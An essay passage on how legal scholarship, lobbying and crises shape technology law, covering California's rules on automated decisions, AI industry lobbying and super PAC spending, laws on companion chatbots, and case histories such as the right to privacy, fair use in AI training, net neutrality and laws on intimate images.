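The SEC probably cites more research than most agencies because its rules have financial effects that researchers can measure, a large academic field studies them, and courts have ruled against it over weak economic analysis. Geoffroy and Lee warn that regulators with different goals will want different kinds of research. Their paper is mainly about accounting, finance and economics, so it is only indirect evidence about law review articles. None of the SEC studies reports separate results for law professors.

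Companies also use the process more than other groups do at agencies besides the SEC. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) found this for both meetings and comments among firms regulated by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites research showing that comments frequently change rules at the Federal Reserve and other agencies, and that companies can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on professionally written comments. Law professors usually write theirs in their spare time. Since *Loper Bright*, federal agencies also have less room to accept an academic's ambitious reading of an old statute.

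### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) had a clearer mandate, because the state's consumer privacy law tells it to write rules giving people rights over businesses' use of automated decision-making technology, including a right to opt out. The agency worked on the rules for several years before formally proposing them in November 2024, and said it had drawn on written comments, public sessions and meetings with stakeholders. Experts may well have influenced the rules during those years.

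The central question was how much a computer must contribute to a decision before the rules apply. CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) covered technology that makes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. The last category could include software that scores job applicants for a manager.

Business groups and their allies objected to this definition. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, said the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that it exceeded the agency's powers and might cover spreadsheets. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank, also asked for a narrower definition. By contrast, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, wanted the rules to cover systems that merely assist a human decision.

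In May 2025 the agency removed "substantially facilitate" from the definition and deleted its definition of artificial intelligence. It also stopped counting criminal justice decisions as "significant", although EPIC had asked it to state that these decisions included sentencing, parole and pretrial risk assessments. TechFreedom thanked the agency for the change to the definition. The table lists the main requests from both rounds of comments, using CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* for the second round and the final text.

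| Issue | Requests for narrower rules | Requests for stricter rules | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Leave out tools that only help a person decide | Cover tools that assist a decision, because people rely on them too much | Only tools that replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it by operating without human involvement |
| Artificial intelligence | Drop the definition, which made the rules too broad | Put AI back, so that companies can't claim an exemption | No separate definition, but AI tools count if they meet the test above |
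| Human reviewers | Require them to consider only "necessary" information | Require that they have enough time and resources | They must understand and analyse the output and other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |

The May 2025 changes mostly moved the rules toward what businesses wanted. Consumer Reports complained that the new draft would leave fewer Californians with insight into important decisions about them, despite sustained work by privacy and labour groups. A coalition letter published by EPIC warned that employers could escape the rules simply by deciding that a system didn't qualify. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still objected to the revised draft and put its direct cost at $1.2 billion. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* reports that the agency made no further substantive changes after the second round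 of comments.

It is harder to say what academics asked for, because the agency's published replies identify commenters only by number. Commenters made the strongest research argument against the narrower definition, which is that a human reviewer may provide little protection because people tend to trust a computer's output too readily (automation bias). But a reader can't tell which of these commenters were academics. The agency did name commenters in an earlier round of privacy rules. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* (2023) attributes five separate points to Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University and sixteen to the US Chamber of Commerce.

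The match between the businesses' requests and the final text also does not prove that their letters caused the changes. Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in April 2025 that its draft could have unintended consequences and large costs, and the agency says its final approach is in line with the efforts of the governor and the legislature. The companies may have persuaded the governor first, or the agency may have feared a lawsuit over its powers. Whichever explanation is right, the research on automation bias was not enough to keep the broader definition in the final text.

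The agency's reply to commenters who raised automation bias may prove useful. The agency refused to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, but it said that analysing a system's output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". Someone who complains that a company's reviewers approve every recommendation in a few seconds could quote that reply. The rules took effect in January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions do not begin until January 2027, so nobody has yet been able to try this argument in an enforcement case.

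## Research, lobbying and crises in legislatures

Legislators have no duty to respond to professors. They also hear from companies' lobbyists, and a sudden disaster can push everything else off the agenda. Researchers have counted how often Congress cites research, tested whether organised groups get the policies they want, and reconstructed how laws passed after crises. The citation counts are the easiest to misread because most of them exclude law reviews.

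### Whose research Congress cites

Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), examined 641,894 documents that the US federal government and think tanks published between 1995 and 2021. They took the documents from Overton, a database that links policy documents to the papers they cite. The share of documents that cited at least one scientific paper rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020.

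The researchers studied 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing records. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. That figure may be a ratio of odds, which is what this kind of statistical model normally produces. If so, a committee that cited science in 20 per cent of its documents under Republicans would do so in about 31 per cent under Democrats, rather than the 36 per cent that "1.8 times as likely" suggests.

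The party difference is probably real, because it also appears when control of a single committee switches parties. After a switch from Republican to Democratic control, a committee's documents cited 196 more papers on average in the next two-year Congress. But a new chair also picks new subjects and new witnesses, and the hearing records include the witnesses' own written statements. A professor who testifies and cites her own articles adds to the count even if no member reads them. Furnas and colleagues leave to future work the task of separating citations used to make a decision from those used only to defend one.

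The two parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers in the data were cited by both, against the 12 to 13 per cent expected if party made no difference. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) puts the share at 6.7 per cent for committees and think tanks together, against an expected 14.1 per cent. The share depends heavily on the counting rule. For Congress alone it is 14.9 per cent in the 2026 paper and 31.1 per cent in one of the 2025 calculations, though both are well below the share expected by chance. The papers that both parties cite tend to be older, and other scientists cite them far more than usual. They cluster in economics and health care. Computer science had only about a fifth to a quarter of the expected overlap, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that both parties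 will cite a paper on AI.

These numbers cover law reviews poorly. Law is one of the 23 fields in the 2025 study, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*. But Overton finds cited papers by searching Crossref, a registry where publishers list their articles, and Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains that it cannot match scholarly papers that Crossref doesn't index. Most law reviews have never registered their articles. In 2021, only two of the 51 student-edited law reviews in a leading citation index did so, and HeinOnline's *Building the Future of Legal Scholarship* (2026) reports that many still lack the permanent identifiers that come with registration.

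A witness could therefore build her testimony on a law review article and the database might record nothing. The law articles it does record probably come mostly from journals with commercial or university publishers, which usually register. (The missing identifiers are also a practical nuisance for legislative staff. According to a librarian at the University of Utah, every link made to a Utah Law Review article before 2017 is now broken.)

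Witness lists are a better guide to whether legislators hear from professors, because they don't depend on citations. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, catalogued 755,540 people who testified to congressional committees between 1960 and 2018. Universities and think tanks supplied 8.45 per cent of the witnesses whose affiliation they could identify, compared with 17 per cent from corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups, and a quarter from federal officials. Committees turned to universities and think tanks more when they were exploring a subject and had no bill yet, and invited more trade associations, unions and membership groups once a bill existed.

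Ban and colleagues also found that after Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, the committees that relied most on Congress's own research staff called far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than more to fill the gap. Losing in-house expertise seems to have made those committees worse at finding outside experts, perhaps because nobody on the staff knew whom to ask.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

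*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment testing whether hearing about research changes what politicians do. The participants were 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers randomly selected 881 of them to invite to a 45-minute session about reminder letters, which tax offices send to encourage people to pay. The presenter explained what the letters looked like and what studies of them had found, and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether it sent such letters.

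In the control group, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came, so the invitation itself was worth about 4 points:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8

That is roughly 33 extra municipalities out of 881, a good result for 45 minutes. In a separate experiment with 764 officials, most changed their beliefs about a childhood programme after learning a study's result, but about a quarter did not.

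The result is the best evidence that research can change policy, but it comes from an unusually easy case. Reminder letters are cheap, a third of municipalities already used them, no industry opposes them, and a mayor can adopt them without a vote in a legislature. Hjort and colleagues point out that a plain recommendation with no studies behind it might have worked as well, and that the mayors heard the findings from an organisation they trusted. If an article proposed strict liability for AI developers, the proposal would need a majority in two chambers. The article would also be arguing for a value judgement, whereas the mayors were told about a measured effect. Scholars could still copy the method of delivery, which was to take the findings to the mayors instead of leaving them to find the studies in journals.

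### What lobbying changes

The best-known estimate of organised groups' influence on policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 policy changes that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the federal government adopted each one within four years. The probability of adoption was about 16 per cent when major interest groups strongly opposed a change and 47 per cent when they strongly favoured it. Average citizens' preferences made almost no difference once the model included those of interest groups and the well-off.

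Critics have mostly attacked the finding about the well-off. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the same proposals, and that the rich got their way only 53 per cent of the time when they disagreed. The finding about groups is less vulnerable to that criticism, but it is still a correlation. Groups may put their effort into proposals that already have a chance, and survey questions never cover proposals that lobbyists kept off the agenda.

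For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington. Four years later, policy had not changed on well over half of them, and the side with more resources was at most slightly more likely to win. The researchers didn't conclude that money is useless, because existing law already reflects earlier victories by the wealthy, and because well-funded groups often work on both sides of an issue.

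The two studies are consistent if blocking a law is much easier than passing one. A company can stop an AI bill by winning at one stage, while the professor who proposed it has to win at every stage, as does a company that wants a new law.

Lobbying can also be worthwhile if it rarely changes the outcome. Karam Kang (2016), studying energy policies before Congress, estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet earned an average return of over 130 per cent because the stakes were so large. If a hypothetical bill would cost a developer $1 billion, reducing its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $10 million. An academic has no comparable reason to spend money on a small change in a bill's chance of passing.

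Organised groups also write bills. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with model legislation from companies and campaign groups. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such models over eight years, and more than 2,100 of them had become law. A professor's model statute competes with these models, usually without an organisation to promote it from state to state.

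### AI companies' lobbying and election spending

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The largest technology companies spend the most. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives 2025 totals of $17.89 million for Amazon and $13.10 million for Alphabet, but those cover all their lobbying, including on taxes and antitrust.

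The AI developers spend less, though their spending is growing fast. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) added up the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia for the third quarter of 2026 and found about $7.5 million in spending, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed in the first quarter by those four companies, Alphabet and Microsoft, more than one for every two members of Congress.

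Election spending is larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several venture capital firms have helped fund the biggest AI network, Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's super PAC by September 2026, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Meta runs a separate group of super PACs. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Meta had put $45 million into one and was putting $65 million into two more.

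News reports give different totals because they count different things. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, WYSU (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $75 million and, according to federal filings, spent $23.5 million. The April figure may include pledges and money raised by groups that don't file with the federal election regulator. By August, AI-focused committees had spent a combined $55.5 million on federal races, and more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state races (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

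Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote his state's law on frontier AI, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary and lost in June. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, of the $50.7 million they spent in all primaries, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He could have lost anyway, but legislators elsewhere will have noticed the sum, and any bills they decided not to introduce as a result won't appear in any dataset.

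The networks' success rates are poor evidence that their money elects people, because both sides mostly backed likely winners. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries and only one had lost. Every candidate Public First backed had also won, except Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described how the industry's committees changed tactics in the autumn, when voters of both parties were increasingly hostile to AI, and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

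The industry has also been unable to get its main request from Congress, a limit on state AI laws. The push failed twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it, NOTUS reported. The first time, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. This is what one would expect from Baumgartner's findings, because the companies were asking for a change. They could be more effective at stopping a federal AI law that a professor had drafted.

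### How a crisis opens the way to a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of sudden legislation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. Kingdon argued that a law becomes possible when, at the same time, people see a problem as urgent, a workable proposal exists and the politics favour it. Kingdon called this short period a policy window.

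A crisis makes legislation urgent overnight, and often easier to pass, because few legislators want to defend whoever caused the harm. But a good statute takes longer to write. Someone has to settle definitions, choose an agency to enforce the rules and check the fit with existing law, and public attention may fade before they finish. So legislative staff use what already exists, which Milton Friedman called "the ideas that are lying around". For example, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it contained surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years.

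Kingdon also found that academics and consultants had more influence over which proposals were available than over which problems got attention. On this view, a scholar who wants to influence legislation should have a proposal ready before a crisis. But nothing in the process checks whether the proposal is any good, which is Roberta Romano's criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

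The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also collapsed. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. In late June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating $3.8 billion in expenses. Within a month the House had approved a much tougher law by 423 votes to 3, and the Senate by 99 to 0.

Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, compared the Act's rules on how companies run themselves with the existing research in finance and accounting. One rule bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, on the theory that the fees make them lenient. Most of the studies Romano reviewed had found no such effect. Research also gave little support to requiring fully independent audit committees. These studies were available in 2002 but hardly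 came up in Congress. The ideas for these rules came from people who had promoted them for years. Arthur Levitt, for instance, tried to restrict consulting by auditors in 2000, when he chaired the SEC, but the accounting firms forced a compromise. They could no longer do so in 2002, after Andersen's disgrace.

Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Romano had read the evidence too narrowly and that later studies supported much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Even if they are right, Congress didn't have those later studies in 2002. John Coffee offered a better defence of crisis legislation in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Investors are numerous and scattered, so they rarely organise, while companies and accountants lobby all the time. Coffee argues that a crisis may be the only moment when investors can win, and that waiting for calmer deliberation would give lobbyists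 control of the decision again.

Romano's account concerns empirical research, but Congress did take up a proposal from legal academics. In March 2002 Richard Painter, a law professor, sent the SEC a letter, signed by about forty other legal academics, asking it to require companies' lawyers to report suspected fraud to senior management and, if management did nothing, to the board. Painter had argued for such a rule in a 1996 article. The SEC declined to act, but in July, six years after the article appeared, Senator John Edwards took up the proposal, and it became section 307 of the Act. The American Bar Association had long resisted making such reporting compulsory, so the section would probably not have passed in an ordinary year.

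### The consumer finance bureau

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had better timing. In the summer of 2007 she published *Unsafe at Any Rate* in Democracy, a political magazine. She wrote that federal regulators would never let a company sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of catching fire, yet lenders could sell a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of putting a family out of its home. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modeled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Credit markets froze within weeks. She and Oren Bar-Gill published a longer version in a law review in late 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed.

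The Obama administration proposed a consumer financial protection agency in June 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The documents support a strong claim of influence, because the article came first, the administration adopted its central idea of one agency to take over consumer protection from several banking regulators, and President Obama publicly credited Warren with the idea. A rival source was the March 2008 proposal by Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary under George W. Bush, to merge financial regulators into three, one of which would police how firms treated customers. Some kind of conduct regulator might therefore have emerged without Warren, but probably not a separate agency devoted to consumers, or at least not in 2010.

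From late 2008 Warren also chaired the panel that oversaw the bank rescue for Congress, and a coalition of consumer groups and unions campaigned for the agency. Under pressure from lobbyists, Congress still dropped a proposed power to make lenders offer simple standard products, exempted most car dealers, and placed the agency inside the Federal Reserve. In 2025 Congress cut the ceiling on the agency's funding by nearly half. Few reform proposals succeed as well as Warren's article did, and its success took a global financial crisis, three years of political work and many concessions.

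### Laws on companion chatbots

AI has already produced a crisis of this kind. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

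New York's legislature passed the first state law on AI companions as part of the budget in May 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed that October, imposes similar duties. It also adds protections against sexual content for users whom the operator knows to be minors, and lets injured users sue.

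Scholars took part in the California campaign, including Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and professor of bioethics at Berkeley, who publicly backed the bill alongside its author, Senator Steve Padilla. But there is little sign that an academic supplied the statutory text, and none that a law review article did. The duty to tell users they are talking to a machine resembles a 2018 California law on bots that try to sell things or influence votes. Both states chose a three-hour interval, though California requires the reminder only for minors. The interval looks more like something one bill borrowed from another, or a round number nobody objected to, than a research finding.

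Before passing SB 243, legislators removed the provision closest to academic work. As introduced in January 2025, the bill required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Psychologists have known since the mid-twentieth century that this pattern of reward keeps people and animals coming back, and researchers have used it to explain compulsive gambling. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, after technology companies campaigned against it.

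Research may matter more now that SB 243 is law. The law requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, on their procedures for users with suicidal thoughts, and to measure such thoughts by evidence-based methods. Someone will have to decide which methods qualify, and clinical researchers can answer that question better than legislators.

### Which comparisons the data allow

Comparisons within one set of data are fairly safe. Ban and colleagues classified every witness in the same way, so it is reasonable to say that business groups sent twice as many witnesses as universities and think tanks. The figures for committees that changed hands are sound for the same reason, as are the lobbying disclosures, which show one company's spending rising over time.

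Comparing the forces with one another is much harder, even where the numbers look alike. In Gilens and Page's data, the adoption rate rose from 16 per cent for policies that interest groups strongly opposed to 47 per cent for those they strongly supported. The session for mayors raised adoption of a letter to taxpayers from 32 to 42 per cent. These figures don't show that lobbying is three times as powerful as research. The first increase spans the full range from strong opposition to strong support, while the second measures the effect of giving mayors information. Gilens and Page also studied contested national policies, and the groups' positions were not randomly assigned.

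Evidence on crises has a worse problem, because the famous cases are all crises that produced laws. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general data security law, even though scholars and legislators had plenty of proposals ready. As with articles, a fair sample would start with the crises and check which ones led to laws.

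It may also be a mistake to ask how much each force contributed to a law. Section 307 depended on Painter's proposal, a scandal and a weakened bar association. If removing any one of them would have stopped it, all three were necessary, and dividing the credit into percentages is meaningless.

For AI, the largest gap in the evidence is in the states, which have passed most of the laws. Matthew Motta, a health policy researcher at Boston University, told The Journalist's Resource that nobody has a dataset for state legislatures comparable to the one on Congress, though he and his team are working on the problem. Until one exists, a claim that scholars shaped a state's AI law has to be based on the history of that bill.

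## Technology laws credited to scholars

People who think scholars can shape the rules for new technology usually point to a handful of examples. Six of the best known concern privacy, fair use, net neutrality, intimate images, automated decisions and brain data. To make the sample less one-sided, this section also covers two proposals that failed. One would have given robots their own legal status, and the other would have made online platforms owe their users the kind of loyalty doctors owe patients.

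### The right to privacy

Warren and Brandeis wrote *The Right to Privacy* when portable cameras and gossip columns were new. They pointed out that courts already stopped people from publishing other people's letters and private drawings. They argued that these decisions rested on a wider right "to be let alone", and that people should therefore be able to sue over invasions of privacy.

"The Right to Privacy" (1890) argued for a legal right that New York's highest court rejected in 1902 by four votes to three. A flour company had printed a teenage girl's portrait on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. After a public outcry, the state passed a statute in 1903 that covered only the use of a name or picture for advertising or trade. In 1905 Georgia's Supreme Court ruled on an insurance company's use of a man's photograph in a newspaper advertisement. It declined to follow New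 York and accepted a general right to privacy, drawing heavily on the article.

In 1960 William Prosser, the leading American scholar of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), sorted more than 300 privacy cases into four wrongs: intruding on someone's private affairs, publishing private facts, presenting a person in a false light, and using a name or likeness for gain. Prosser also led the revision of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often consult. The Institute adopted the four categories, and most state courts followed. Neil Richards and Daniel Solove argued in 2010 that Prosser had made the law orderly but also rigid, so that courts struggled to fit newer harms, such as the mass collection of data, into his categories.

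Brandeis joined the Supreme Court in 1916, more than a decade after the Georgia decision, so his office can't explain why courts first accepted the right. It does help explain what happened later. In 1928 he dissented from a ruling that let federal agents tap telephones without a warrant, and in 1967 the Court adopted his view. His office probably also added to the article's fame.

England gives a rough idea of what might have happened without Warren and Brandeis's article. The article relied on English decisions, and England had the same cameras and a livelier gossip press, but its judges never created a general right to privacy. The House of Lords still refused to create one in 2003. This comparison is better evidence of the article's influence than any citation, although the two legal systems differ in other ways.

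The right to privacy has lasted, though not quite as its inventors intended. They mainly wanted to restrain newspapers, but since 1975 the Supreme Court has mostly protected newspapers that publish true information they obtained lawfully. Claims over the commercial use of someone's face have been more successful.

### Transformative use, from parody to AI training

American copyright law lets people copy without permission when the use is fair. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. It doesn't explain how to weigh them. In 1990 Pierre Leval, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, published *Toward a Fair Use Standard* in the Harvard Law Review. The appeals court had recently rejected his reasoning in two cases about biographers who quoted unpublished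 writings. Leval argued that the first factor should depend mainly on whether the use was "transformative", meaning that it used the material in a different manner or for a different purpose.

Four years later the Supreme Court took up the idea in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a dispute over a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The unanimous opinion used Leval's word and cited the article repeatedly. The change came without a crisis and needed no lobbying. The justices would probably have protected parody anyway, and judges had already discussed a similar idea under the name "productive use". But Leval's version spread far beyond parody. In a 2019 study of fair use decisions up to the start of 2017, Jiarui Liu found that defendants won 94 per cent of the decisive rulings in which the court considered their use transformative.

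Leval's position as a judge mattered more than Brandeis's did. He knew which questions trial judges had to answer, and other judges knew him. He joined the appeals court in 1993, and in 2015 he wrote its opinion allowing Google to scan millions of books to make them searchable. The opinion applied his own article in a binding precedent, which a professor could not have done. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). It held that licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from, which counted against fair use.

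Judges now have to apply Leval's term "transformative" to AI models trained on copyrighted work. Ross Intelligence built an AI search engine for lawyers. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at the rival service Westlaw add to court opinions. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, left most of the dispute for a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and rejected Ross's fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025). He held that the use was not transformative because Ross had copied the headnotes to build a competing product.

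Two judges in northern California reached the opposite conclusion about generative AI that June. William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the company's Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use (Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated copies. According to his *Order on Fair Use*, the company had downloaded at least seven million pirated copies from two sites. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Vince Chhabria found Meta's training on books highly transformative and ruled for the company.

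But the two judges disagreed about how much weight that finding should carry. Alsup thought competition from AI-written books was no more a copyright harm than competition from children taught to write at school. Chhabria thought a flood of AI-written books could harm authors so much that even a highly transformative use would be unfair. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs might well have won if they had presented evidence of this "market dilution". The US Copyright Office had made a similar argument in a draft report the month before.

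No appeals court has ruled on fair use in either California case. Anthropic settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* describes an appeal that concerns only lawyers' fees. In June 2026, thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. A first trial over Meta's alleged use of pirated books is due to start on 3 May 2027, in a case brought by another publisher.

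The first appeals ruling came in the Ross case on 29 September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld Bibas's decision. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases against OpenAI or Meta. Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, reported that on 2 December the court refused to rehear the case and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

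The same appeals court had applied the same concept in a defendant's favor that April. It found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, was probably making fair use of copyrighted standards when it republished them word for word, because its purpose was to tell people what the law is. Ross relied on that decision and still lost. After the oral argument in Ross's case, Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had noted that UpCodes won partly because its opponent failed to prove harm to its market.

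The biggest pending dispute is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein must decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft needed permission from the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others to train AI on their work. He accepted 56 amicus briefs in November, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Several came from law professors who formally support neither side, though their arguments can still favor one. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls the training "profoundly transformative" and argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. Accepting that argument would be a large win for OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, answers that the Warhol decision significantly undermined the earlier rulings on which OpenAI relies, and tries to distinguish this case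 from Leval's Google Books opinion. Leval was a judge on Stein's court when he wrote his fair use article, and any appeal will go to the court for which he wrote the Google Books opinion.

Leval's article certainly influenced these cases. Lawyers on both sides argue in its terms, and it gave AI companies their best argument. But a judge can use his test to reach either result, so the article doesn't seem to have determined who wins. Bibas and Alsup asked the same question four months apart and answered it differently, mainly because Ross had built a rival to the source it copied.

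### Net neutrality

Tim Wu, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, popularised the term "network neutrality" in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003). Wu surveyed the contracts of American broadband providers and found that many restricted harmless uses, such as running a home network. He proposed that providers be free to protect their own networks but not to discriminate among customers' applications.

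Within a year the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had taken up the idea and asked providers to respect a set of "internet freedoms". In 2005 the FCC adopted similar principles as a non-binding policy. In 2007 customers discovered that the cable company Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. The FCC tried to punish Comcast, but a court ruled in 2010 that the agency lacked the power. The FCC issued binding rules that December, lost most of them in court in 2014, and adopted much stronger ones in 2015 after President Obama backed them and millions of people sent comments. It repealed those rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024.

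On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules. The case depended on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which the FCC may regulate much like the telephone network, or an "information service", which it may not. Another court had upheld the 2015 version of the rules because the agency's reading of the statute was reasonable. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, the Cincinnati judges had to find the best reading themselves, and they concluded that broadband is an information service. Congress never settled the question, although members introduced many bills.

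Wu named net neutrality, explained the harm clearly and drafted a rule, and he later promoted the policy as a White House adviser from 2021 to 2023. But others had reasons to want a similar rule. Telephone companies had been required to carry everyone's calls for most of a century. Lawrence Lessig and Mark Lemley had already argued for keeping the internet open, and Google and Netflix had money at stake. Without Wu, there would probably still have been a fight over broadband discrimination, under a different name.

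Net neutrality has lasted better outside the FCC. California passed a law requiring it in 2018, which survived a challenge in federal court, and the European Union has had rules on open internet access since 2015. Legislatures passed both, so neither depended on a disputed reading of an old statute.

### Intimate images shared without consent

New Jersey made it a crime in 2004 to publish someone's intimate images without consent, but few states had followed when Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks began arguing for such laws. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Wake Forest Law Review, 2014), they argued that sharing a picture with one person is not consent to publish it, and that existing harassment and copyright laws left most victims without a remedy. They also responded to the expected objection that a ban would violate free speech.

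Franks also drafted a model statute, advised legislators in many states, and helped to lead the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. Holly Jacobs had founded the organisation after an unknown person posted private images of her online. Late in the summer of 2014, hackers released private photographs of Jennifer Lawrence and other actresses, which drew wide attention to the problem. In May 2025, South Carolina became the last state to pass a law against posting such images without consent.

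President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act the same month. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Most of the immediate pressure for the law came from outside academia. In 2023, classmates used AI to make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls in Texas and New Jersey. Two of the girls campaigned for a federal law, Senator Ted Cruz sponsored the bill, and Melania Trump promoted it. The House passed it 409 to 2.

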